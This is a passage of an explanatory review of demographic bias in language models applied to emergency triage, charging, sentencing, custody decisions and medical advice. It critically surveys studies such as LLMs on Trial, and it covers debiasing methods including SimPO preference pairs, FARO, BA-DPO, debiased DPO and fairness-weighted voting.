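Guey and colleagues gave 11 models the transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a man loitering near a monument wore Islamic dress. The measure of bias was the difference in average priority between them:

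$$\delta = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

where $\bar{s}_A$ is the average level for the version with the detail and $\bar{s}_B$ the average for the version without it. For sex, version A had a woman and version B a man in the same role.

As in McCalla and colleagues' eating disorder cases, the models showed bias mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear from the call, and very little when the facts made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by sex and then race. The bias by sex was much larger in Mandarin and the bias by race was larger in English, so a police force that tested a model in one language could miss a problem in another. In some scenarios the bias was the opposite of the expected stereotype.

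The study's design supports weaker conclusions about race and religion than it appears to. It compares a suspect described as a Black man with one the caller doesn't describe, not with one described as white. The model could therefore be assigning a higher priority partly because the call includes any description at all. There were also only five scenarios for each characteristic. The 30 runs of each version differed only in phrases such as "Hello, yes, okay" at the start or end, so the 19,800 answers provide much less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

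### From a statement to a charge

Calder and colleagues traced the likely effects of language models through the criminal justice system of England and Wales. They list 15 police tasks, 17 risks and 42 examples, most of them hypothetical. In one real example, from the Hertfordshire trial, a tool called ADA added to a witness statement that a woman was of average height with brown hair, though nobody had described her in the interview. This shows that a tool can put an unfounded description of a person into evidence, although the mistake wasn't demographic bias.

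Their hypothetical examples show how a biased phrase could pass from one document to another and affect a charging decision. Suppose an officer's notes on a domestic assault dwell on how much the victim had drunk, a model repeats this emphasis in her statement, and another tool uses the statement to write the case summary. Before charging someone with a serious offence, prosecutors consider whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A summary that makes the victim seem unreliable could cause the case to fail the first test. A model that added incriminating details about a suspect could lead to a charge that the real evidence doesn't support.

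A guilty plea removes one chance to catch the mistake, because there is no trial at which to question the witness. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. After a plea, the prosecution may rely on the summary at sentencing, and the same errors can enter later assessments for prison or parole.

Bias can affect decisions more directly through risk forms. In another hypothetical example, a model fills in a domestic abuse risk assessment from an interview and scores people differently according to their sex or race. A score that is too high could help send someone to prison who should have stayed in the community, and one that is too low could lead to the release of someone dangerous. Inspectors have already criticised the quality of risk assessments that probation staff write, particularly for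 offenders from ethnic minorities, so a model that learned from those assessments could repeat their faults.

The evidence is better for some links in this chain than for others. Earlier research found that models gave different emphasis to men and women when summarising care records, but Calder and colleagues cite no such test on police files. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* warns that generative models tend to strengthen the positive or negative tone of a text, which could amplify a slight prejudice in a report, but it does not measure this effect. Nobody has yet traced a biased phrase from a model's draft to a real charge or sentence.

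Witnesses who speak a dialect, or speak English as a second language, are at particular risk because if a tool misunderstands them, the defence can point to differences between their written statement and what they say in court. If the statement keeps the dialect, another model that reads it may show the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. A model's safeguards may also remove offensive words, including a slur that could be the evidence of racial hostility in an alleged racist assault.

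### COMPAS and the dispute over fair risk scores

COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, calculates a risk score from criminal records and answers to a questionnaire. It is not a language model. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also correct.

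Suppose a score is calibrated, so that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk are later rearrested. Group A has 50 high-risk people and group B has 25:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk and rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| High-risk and not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Low-risk and rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Low-risk and not rearrested | 40 | 60 |
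| False alarms among those not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Missed cases among those rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk, although the rating means the same thing in both groups. This is the conflict that Chouldechova proved, and it follows from the arithmetic of the table:

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

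Here $F$ is the rate of false alarms, $p$ is the share of the group that is rearrested, $v$ is the share of high-risk people who are rearrested, and $m$ is the share of cases missed. If $v$ and $m$ are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, $F$ must differ too, unless the score is perfect or never correctly flags anyone.

Neither side's measure can show whether the recorded difference in rearrests is fair. If the police stop one group more often, they will arrest more of its members for the same behavior, and a score calibrated to rearrests will rate the group as higher risk. The two measures would conflict in the same way if a language model produced the risk rating.

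### Sentences from 16 language models

In *LLMs on Trial*, the largest test of models as sentencing judges, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to produce 177,100 versions. The details covered 65 characteristics, 25 about the crime and the people involved (such as the defendant's sex or the time of day) and 40 about the proceedings (such as the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast online).

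These details are extra-legal, meaning they have no legal bearing on the sentence. The researchers excluded cases where a characteristic did have legal weight. For example, they left out bribery and other official crimes when they varied the defendant's occupation, and defendants under 18 or over 75 when they varied age. The prompt told each model to act as a judge of Chinese law and give a sentence in months.

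The study used three measures. Inconsistency is how often the answer changed with the detail:

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\,p_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

where $p_l$ is the share of cases in which changing characteristic $l$ changed the answer and $w_l$ is the number of usable cases. Bias is a consistent shift in one direction, which the researchers estimated by regression:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \gamma + \alpha\,T + \beta_i + \varepsilon$$

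$T$ is 1 if the detail is present and 0 if it isn't, $\gamma$ is a constant, $\beta_i$ accounts for everything particular to case $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 means a sentence about 11% longer. The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, is whether the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If the real sentence is 150 months for everyone and a model gives men 100 and women 200, the model is biased but equally inaccurate for both.

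The table shows results for the 15 models tested at the least random setting. The last column is calculated from the regression figures, and a dash means the paper lists no significant effect of the defendant's sex.

| Model | Answer changed | Characteristics with a significant effect, of 65 | Average error, months | Women's sentences compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 39 | 48.0 | −3% |
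| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 10.2% | 33 | 57.1 | +4% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 30 | 56.1 | +11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 61.8 | −4% |
| GLM 4 | 14.2% | 27 | 60.2 | −3% |
| GLM 4 Flash | 7.5% | 26 | 73.4 | +6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 26 | 61.4 | – |
| LFM 7B | 19.1% | 26 | 62.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 25 | 80.0 | +11% |
| Mistral NeMo | 11.9% | 25 | 59.3 | +8% |
| Nova Micro | 21.6% | 24 | 68.3 | – |
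| Nova Lite | 18.6% | 23 | 58.1 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% | 22 | 46.3 | +7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 18.6% | 19 | 69.7 | – |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 12 | 111.1 | – |

By chance alone, about 10 of the 96 comparisons for each model would look significant. Every model except LFM 40B clearly exceeded that number, and 14 of the 15 had significantly unequal errors. In Hu and colleagues' own figures, six of the nine models with a listed effect gave women longer sentences, which contradicts their statement that models generally treat women more leniently, as human judges do.

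Other results also differ from the usual pattern of prejudice. Six of the eight models significantly affected by the defendant's ethnicity gave ethnic minorities shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants, by up to 13%. All eight models significantly affected by the victim's ethnicity gave longer sentences when the victim belonged to a minority. Most of the models that responded to the defendant's wealth were more lenient toward defendants with no savings. LFM 7B cut its sentences by about 40% when told that the judge had no savings, although a judge's wealth should not affect a sentence.

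Some of the differences are easier to defend. Several models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case or when the defendant had been under restrictions before trial. Serious cases tend to have these features, so the models may have treated them as signs of facts missing from the description. A model could also wrongly treat an odd remark about the judge's finances as relevant, since people rarely mention irrelevant facts. Real case files would contain fewer such distractions.

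Counting significant effects is a poor way to rank models because the same effect is easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less. LFM 40B's low count may therefore reflect its erratic sentencing. This could also explain why more accurate models appeared more biased and why the count fell when the researchers increased the randomness. The inconsistency score has a related weakness because it includes changes that would occur even if a model read the same case twice.

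The models' inaccuracy is a more basic problem than their bias. Their prison sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so many must have been far too long. By comparison, an 11% bias adds about four months to a three-year sentence. Most of the models were small, and all were released between January 2024 and January 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate. But within this sample, neither newer nor larger models were less biased.

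### Sympathy and prestige

Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. Some read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about a Serb who mocked the tribunal. Each judge also received one of two real precedents, one supporting the conviction and the other supporting its reversal. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to the precedent.

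GPT-4o did the opposite, following the precedent and ignoring the defendant's character, as law students had done in a similar experiment. Other models largely behaved the same way. This seems to conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose models reacted to many kinds of irrelevant details. A likely reason for the difference is that a clear precedent settled the appeal, while choosing a sentence in months leaves wide discretion, as does assessing an ambiguous emergency call. The appeal experiment also tested only one set of facts, and its two defendants differed in nationality as well as character.

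Posner and Saran leave open whether the model was better or worse than the judges, since lawyers have long disagreed about how far a judge should depart from a rule that gives a harsh result. Whether a judge should ignore sympathy also depends on the task. Remorse has no bearing on whether an old conviction was legally sound, but many courts properly consider it when they choose a sentence.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models with published results for people. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. People rate the student's moral character 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate breaks it. The models' ratings rose by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). If a model showed the same bias in a trial, it might rate a complainant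 as more believable because she says she was harmed, even though the harm is the point in dispute.

People also tend to judge a sexual assault victim more harshly if she had at first consented to intimacy. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but the evidence is thin. Only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 answered both forms of the question. Both gave the victim the maximum rating of 9 each time, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

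The tests of prestige had mixed results:

| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious company loses a discrimination case | Pays 3 times as much | Pays 1.6 to 3.1 times as much |
| Embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| Expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

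Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer to the last two questions, so those rows cover four models. The effects are smaller than in people, which is encouraging, but the human figures come from separate studies with different stories, and each model answered only about ten times per version. Some differences may also be reasonable, since a court might punish a doctor more severely for abusing patients' trust, or order a large company to pay more so that the penalty has some effect.

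### Dividing a child's time after divorce

In civil disputes, the person acting on a model's answer is often a layperson without a lawyer. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models how a Czech court should divide the children's time between divorcing parents. One parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence. The researchers called the parents either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2 and left the other facts unchanged. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 were usable.

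The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem. The last column is the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1, which removes differences due to the parents' order or circumstances.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Extra gap with names, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 5.0 |
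| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 |

Three models therefore gave the mother more time when the names revealed her sex. Llama's small gap was the same without the names, although Harašta and colleagues write that Eve did better than the neutral parent in every model. Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so the models may have guessed that this parent was the mother even in the neutral version. The last column could therefore understate the bias.

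Claude's figures need checking before anyone relies on them. When a parent had been violent towards the other, Claude gave that parent 27% of the time with the children if named Adam, 30% if given the neutral label Parent2, and 68% if named Eve. When a parent had repeatedly hurt the children, Parent2 received 3% and Eve 67%. Eve's high shares could reflect a strong preference for mothers, or the software may sometimes have recorded the wrong parent's share, since 68% is close to the 70% the other parent would get if Eve were awarded 30%. The researchers kept few of the raw answers, so a recording error is hard to rule out. They also ran no significance tests and describe the results as preliminary.

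A model could also favor mothers because it is predicting what courts do. Czech law is neutral between the sexes, but in 2024 mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases, down from 86.6% in 2012. Even an accurate forecast can cause harm if it leads a father to give up a reasonable claim. A useful answer would separate what the law requires from how courts have tended to decide.

### Helping defendants to prove racial disparity

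Language models can also help people challenge unequal sentences. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to show intentional discrimination in their own case, which made statistics about other cases almost useless. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 instead lets defendants use statistics to show that prosecutors in the county sought heavier charges, or courts imposed heavier sentences, against people of the defendant's race than against people of other races in similar cases. A later law extended this right to people already convicted.

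The statistical work for these claims is expensive. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on such a claim after hearing evidence. Two failed because the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for giving no examples of similar people who were charged differently. Komarla founded Redo.io, a free platform that lets a lawyer select comparable cases from 95,000 California prison records. Ordinary software calculates the disparity, and GPT-5-mini only writes the report explaining it.

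This division of labor is sensible, because language models often make mistakes in statistical calculations. The software compares groups in two main ways:

$$\text{Relative risk} = \frac{A/(A+B)}{C/(C+D)} \qquad \text{Odds ratio} = \frac{A \times D}{B \times C}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the numbers of non-White defendants who did and did not receive the heavier sentence, and $C$ and $D$ are the corresponding numbers for White defendants. If 40 of 100 non-White defendants and 20 of 100 White defendants received the heavier sentence, the relative risk is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.67. As with the depression diagnoses, the odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood, and the report needs to make that clear to the court.

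People with some university training in statistics scored 30 reports from 0 to 1, as did GPT-5-mini itself. The people's scores averaged 0.76 and the model's averaged 0.71. The reports did well at explaining whether a result was statistically significant (0.84 from the people), worse at comparing the different methods (0.78) and worst at explaining what small or unbalanced samples meant (about 0.6). This last weakness matters in court, where the other side can easily attack a claim based on a handful of cases. The scores measure how well each report explained its figures, not whether using it helped a defendant.

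The reports received a perfect score for attributing disparities to systemic causes instead of inherent criminality. But the prompt included an instruction to do this, so the score mostly measures whether the model followed it. Avoiding racist explanations is right, but a gap could also come from unrecorded differences between the cases, and an expert witness would have to say so. The records include only convictions that led to prison, so they can't show whether White defendants more often avoided prison or a charge. Komarla acknowledges these limits and says that a lawyer must check each report before filing it.

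### What alignment may have contributed

As in healthcare, none of these experiments included a base model, so the role of alignment is unknown. Shorter sentences for minority defendants and longer ones for crimes against minorities would fit overcorrection. Longer sentences for women would not fit it if training against discrimination has the same effect here as it seems to have in hiring. The generous view of victims could come from training to respond kindly to people in distress, but people show the same tendency, so the model could equally have learned it from ordinary text.

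Hu and colleagues' prompts also make it harder to infer a cause. They began by telling the model to ignore its identity as an AI, which may have weakened some of the caution it learned in alignment training. Developers have published base versions of several models in that study, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral NeMo, so researchers could run the missing comparison between base and aligned models on the same judgments.

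## Reducing bias in training and at the time of use

A developer can try to reduce a bias without knowing which stage of training caused it. They can change the preference data, the reward, the training loss or the way the finished model reaches an answer. Experiments have had some success with each, but researchers had planted many of the biases, and only a few tests involved medical or criminal cases.

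### Preference pairs that favor the fair answer

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, built preference pairs for medical models without human labellers. A stronger model, the teacher, first answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. A program then picks demographic details at random, the teacher adds them to the question, and the model in training answers the new version twice. The answer closer in meaning to the teacher's original answer is marked as preferred.

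Suppose the question is whether a patient in severe pain after surgery should get a strong painkiller, and the teacher recommends a short course. The program picks "Black" and "woman". One of the model's answers about the Black woman recommends a short course, and the other recommends waiting to see whether she still complains tomorrow. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

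$$\text{sim}(y, y_T) = \frac{e(y)\cdot e(y_T)}{\lVert e(y)\rVert\,\lVert e(y_T)\rVert}$$

Here $y$ is one of the model's answers, $y_T$ is the teacher's answer and $e$ is the vector. If the first answer scores 0.93 and the second 0.71, the training example pairs the question about the Black woman with the short course as the preferred answer and the delay as the rejected one.

Poulain and colleagues used about 1,500 questions, with Gemini as the teacher, to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their preference method was SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model:

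$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead, and $\beta$ now only sets the scale. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

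The tests used cases about pain treatment, referrals, scans and triage, changing only the patient's race and sex. Before training, the probability that OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, would recommend a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups on six of ten questions, and by 35 points on one. Training narrowed the gaps between groups by varying amounts across the models and tasks, with no major drop in accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research.

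The loss does not compare groups directly. If the model's answers for every group move towards the same teacher answer, the differences between groups should shrink, but the winning answer need not be fair. If both answers about the Black woman recommended waiting, one would still win. The method also worked nearly as well when each model acted as its own teacher, so most of the benefit probably comes from using the same fixed answer for every group, not from Gemini's better judgement. If that answer is wrong, the method teaches the model to repeat the error for every group, and testing it with questions about research papers would not necessarily reveal the problem.

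Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) concluded in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning could reduce gender bias while adding bias between ethnic groups. They rewrote difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* with patients of different sexes and ethnicities. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a balanced set of these cases, with 1,409 examples for choosing a diagnosis or treatment and 4,044 for explaining the choice.

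A developer who checks only the targeted characteristic would miss such a change. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's results for sex changed when Benkirane and colleagues also varied ethnicity. The model was equally accurate for men and for patients of unstated sex when only sex varied, but 3.8 points more accurate for men when both varied. The two tests used different sets of cases, which may explain part of the change.

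### A fairness constraint on the reward

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the fairness requirement into the training of the reward model. Their method, FARO, keeps one reward model for everyone, whereas PA-RLHF gives each cluster of raters its own. Each comparison needs a label for a sensitive characteristic $S$, such as sex. For each group $i$, FARO calculates the average probability that the reward model gives to the labellers' actual choices:

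$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\mid S=i\big]$$

It then trains the reward model on the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ plus a penalty for unequal averages:

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}_R(\phi) + \sum_{i\ge 2}\lambda_i\big(|q_1-q_i|-\gamma_i\big)$$

Group 1 is the reference group, $\gamma_i$ is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty for exceeding it. If $q_1$ is 0.80, $q_2$ is 0.68 and the tolerance is 0.05, the gap of 0.12 exceeds the tolerance by 0.07. The algorithm raises $\lambda_2$ and retrains the reward model, repeating both steps until the penalty outweighs the accuracy lost by closing the gap. Comparing every group with group 1 keeps the number of constraints manageable, but two other groups can then differ by as much as the sum of their tolerances.

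This version of the constraint is called demographic parity. FARO can instead require equal averages among pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and, separately, among pairs it ranks incorrectly (equalized odds), or within each level of a permitted characteristic such as age. Choi and colleagues call the last version counterfactual fairness, but it compares averages rather than changing the group marker in an individual case.

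The constraint makes the reward model fit each group's labels equally well, but it doesn't correct prejudice in the labels. Suppose labellers prefer the emergency room for a young man and an appointment for a young woman with the same symptoms. A reward model that gives each of these choices a probability of 0.8 satisfies the constraint. But its reward for the emergency room minus its reward for an appointment is 1.39 for the man and −1.39 for the woman. A constraint on the difference between those two values would limit this prejudice, but it would need matched cases.

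FARO comes with a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the violation of the fairness constraint is no larger than

$$\rho + c_1\,R\,T^{-1/2} + c_2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n_{\min}}$$

beyond the tolerance. Here $\rho$ is the error from imperfect training within each round, $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is the highest permitted price, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. $c_1$ and $c_2$ stand for constants and minor factors. More computing reduces the first two terms, but halving the last one takes four times as many comparisons from the smallest group, which is often the hardest to recruit.

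The guarantee applies to a reward model whose parameters are averaged over all $T$ rounds, and its proof requires the constraints to be convex in those parameters. They generally aren't for neural networks, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the models that Choi and colleagues tested. Equal average probabilities across groups also don't ensure that the reward model ranks pairs equally accurately in each group. If it gave every labelled choice a probability of 0.51 in one group and 0.49 in another, the gap would be only 0.02, but it would rank every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

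A second theorem is meant to show that a language model trained on the constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that a more equal reward always produces a more equal model, but an equal reward preserves the SFT model's bias. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the SFT model favors an appointment over the emergency room by three to one for a young woman but is evenly split for a young man. Giving both patients even odds then requires an unequal reward that favors the emergency room by 1.1 points for the woman alone.

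The experiments used BBQ, a set of questions in which the right answer to an ambiguous item is that there isn't enough information. The table gives the bias score on those items, where zero means no leaning towards stereotypes:

| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Parity within permitted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
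| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Accuracy never fell by more than two points. The researchers used the reward model to choose among the answers and compared its choices with the original language model's, but they did not include a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the data.

A smaller experiment on American census records about employment did include an unconstrained version. The demographic parity constraint reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 but left the equalized odds gap at about 0.11. A developer who uses FARO therefore still has to choose a fairness standard, and meeting that standard may not improve results on the others.

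### Allowing for biased labellers

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, changed the DPO loss to allow for labellers who favor some feature of an answer regardless of its quality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log(\rho_w/\rho_l) + \theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\big]$$

The first term inside $\sigma$ is the same as in DPO. The variable $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is labeller $k$'s estimated bias towards the feature. Training fits $\theta_k$ and the language model together.

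The new term makes a comparison count for less when bias could explain the result. Suppose training has not yet changed the language model and $\theta_k$ is 1. If only the winning answer has the feature, the comparison gets a weight of 0.27 instead of DPO's 0.5. If only the losing answer has it, the labeller chose against their bias, and the weight rises to 0.73. When both answers have the feature or neither does, the weight is the same as in DPO.

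To test this on social markers, Ferrara and colleagues ended each answer in a public dataset with a signature, using first names that suggest a woman or man and a Black or white person. They then simulated 60 labellers who on average favored women's names and Black names. The table shows how likely each model was to sign with such a name:

| Model and name | Before preference training | DPO | BA-DPO |
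|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, woman's name | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black name | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, woman's name | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black name | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

DPO and BA-DPO started from the same balanced model, so their results are unusually clear evidence of what preference training can do. DPO turned a moderate bias in the labels into a near-certain preference in the model. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift without lowering the quality scores given by a separate judge. It adds one number per feature, or one per labeller and feature, so it needs little more computation than DPO.

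The test also favoured the method, because the simulated labellers voted according to the formula that BA-DPO assumes. With real labellers, who preferred long answers, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Ferrara and colleagues found no public dataset that identifies its labellers and contains answers with markers of sex or race, so the method has not been tested on real social prejudice.

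The labels also can't show whether a preference shared by all the labellers is prejudice or good judgement. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can show how labellers' biases differ but not their average bias. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. A developer can set a different target, such as half of all answers, but has to justify it on grounds other than the labels.

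Applying BA-DPO to triage would take some care. The patient's sex is in the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and the term BA-DPO adds vanishes. A developer could instead define the feature as "advises an appointment when the patient is a woman". But the default setting would then preserve the rate at which the starting model gives women that advice, including any bias reflected in that rate.

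### When a correction moves the bias

BA-DPO corrects only the features that a developer names. In the experiment with signatures, naming just one of the two biases removed only part of it and left the other in the model.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO, an older method that penalizes length. The labellers liked Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as much as they liked long answers. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. But 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 58% before preference training and 62% after ordinary DPO. Penalizing length apparently pushed the model toward formatting instead. A weaker penalty avoided the collapse in length but left the model favoring short answers. Fein and colleagues found a similar overshoot in reward models whose developers had tried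 to remove a preference for length.

These are matters of style, but the same thing could happen with social bias. If labellers' prejudice against poor patients affects their choices, penalizing answers that mention income might lead a model to rely on insurance or housing instead. None of these studies tested this.

### Correcting an AI judge

AI judges make errors that have nothing to do with social groups. They may favor the answer they see first, the longer answer or the one that most resembles their own writing. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, designed Debiased DPO to correct such errors using a small number of trusted labels:

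$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB-DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss on a pair with label $z$, where $z$ is the trusted label and $\hat z$ is the AI judge's. The first sum is ordinary DPO on $N$ pairs that only the AI judge has labelled. For the second, the judge also labels the $n$ trusted pairs, and the bracket is the difference in loss between the two labels, which is zero when they agree. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference in the kinds of answers the trusted pairs contain.

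In each of three tasks, the researchers exaggerated one of the judge's errors and supplied trusted labels for 20% of the data. In a summarization task, the judge favored long summaries and agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in 71.8% of comparisons. Debiased DPO raised this to 74.6%, less than a third of the way to the 81.6% that DPO reached with trusted labels throughout. When only 5% of the labels (about 740) were trusted, debiased DPO still did better than ordinary DPO, at 69.5% against 67.1%.

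In the dialogue task, where the judge favored its own style, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 59.7%. A second evaluator, not used in training, measured a smaller rise, from 53.8% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error.

Xia and colleagues used labels from other AI models as the trusted labels in all three tasks, although the method is meant for human labels. They did not test it on stereotypes. In principle, the method could correct a judge that is more prejudiced than the people who supply the trusted labels. If those people share the judge's prejudice, the correction will leave it in place, and if they are more prejudiced than the judge, the correction will make the model more prejudiced.

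### Giving biased reasoning less weight

A hospital or court that can't retrain a model can still change how it reaches a decision. Many systems have a model work through a problem several times and then take a majority vote. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, let the model write 32 chains of reasoning and gave the fairer ones more weight in the vote. A small fairness reward model $f$ scores every step $z_{k,t}$ of chain $k$, and the chain's score is the average over its $T_k$ steps:

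$$r_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\sigma\big(f(z_{k,t})\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The method selects the answer with the largest total weight $w_k$. A high temperature $\tau$ makes this an ordinary majority vote, while a very low one selects the fairest chain's answer.

In one of their examples, two chains give different answers about the same defendant's risk of reoffending. The first gives a low risk based on the absence of previous charges and scores 0.931. The second gives a high risk based on statistics about young Black men and scores 0.699. At a temperature of 0.2, the first chain counts for about 3.2 times as much as the second. If all 32 chains had one of these two scores, it would take at least eight neutral chains to outvote the ones that relied on race.

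The fairness model was trained on 255,000 reasoning steps on BBQ questions, each of which GPT-4o-mini had labeled as biased or unbiased. Training took about two hours on four graphics processors. Most of the added computation comes when the model is used, because each decision needs 32 reasoning chains instead of one.

Hall and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS records of American defendants. It reduced the gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% and maintained accuracy. With a different model, Mistral 7B, the method raised accuracy and reduced the combined gap in error rates compared with a majority vote. But it widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often the model correctly rated those who reoffended as high-risk.

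The fairness model scores individual chains only crudely. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters on 75% of steps, but it marked 79% of all steps as unbiased, so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa was only 0.23, compared with 0.61 between the human raters. GPT-4o-mini also tended to mark any mention of a group as biased, and the average weights every step equally. In one case, a chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other facts scored 0.744, while a chain that used race in its conclusion scored 0.745.

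The method also works only on bias that appears in the written reasoning. A model can judge a defendant by dialect without mentioning race, and Hall and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations often misrepresent how they reached an answer. The documentation for their fairness model lists high-stakes decisions as outside its intended use, which rules out bail and sentencing for now.

### Instructions and hidden group markers

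Telling a model to be fair is easy, but it didn't reliably reduce bias in two studies. Hall and colleagues compared their method with an instruction to use only relevant information and avoid being influenced by race, gender, age or income. The instruction reduced the gaps in some tasks but substantially lowered accuracy. Benkirane and colleagues tried similar instructions on clinical cases, with and without a request to reason step by step, and concluded that prompts alone were not enough. The effect depended on the model and the group of patients, so a hospital that changes its AI supplier can't assume that its old prompt will still work.

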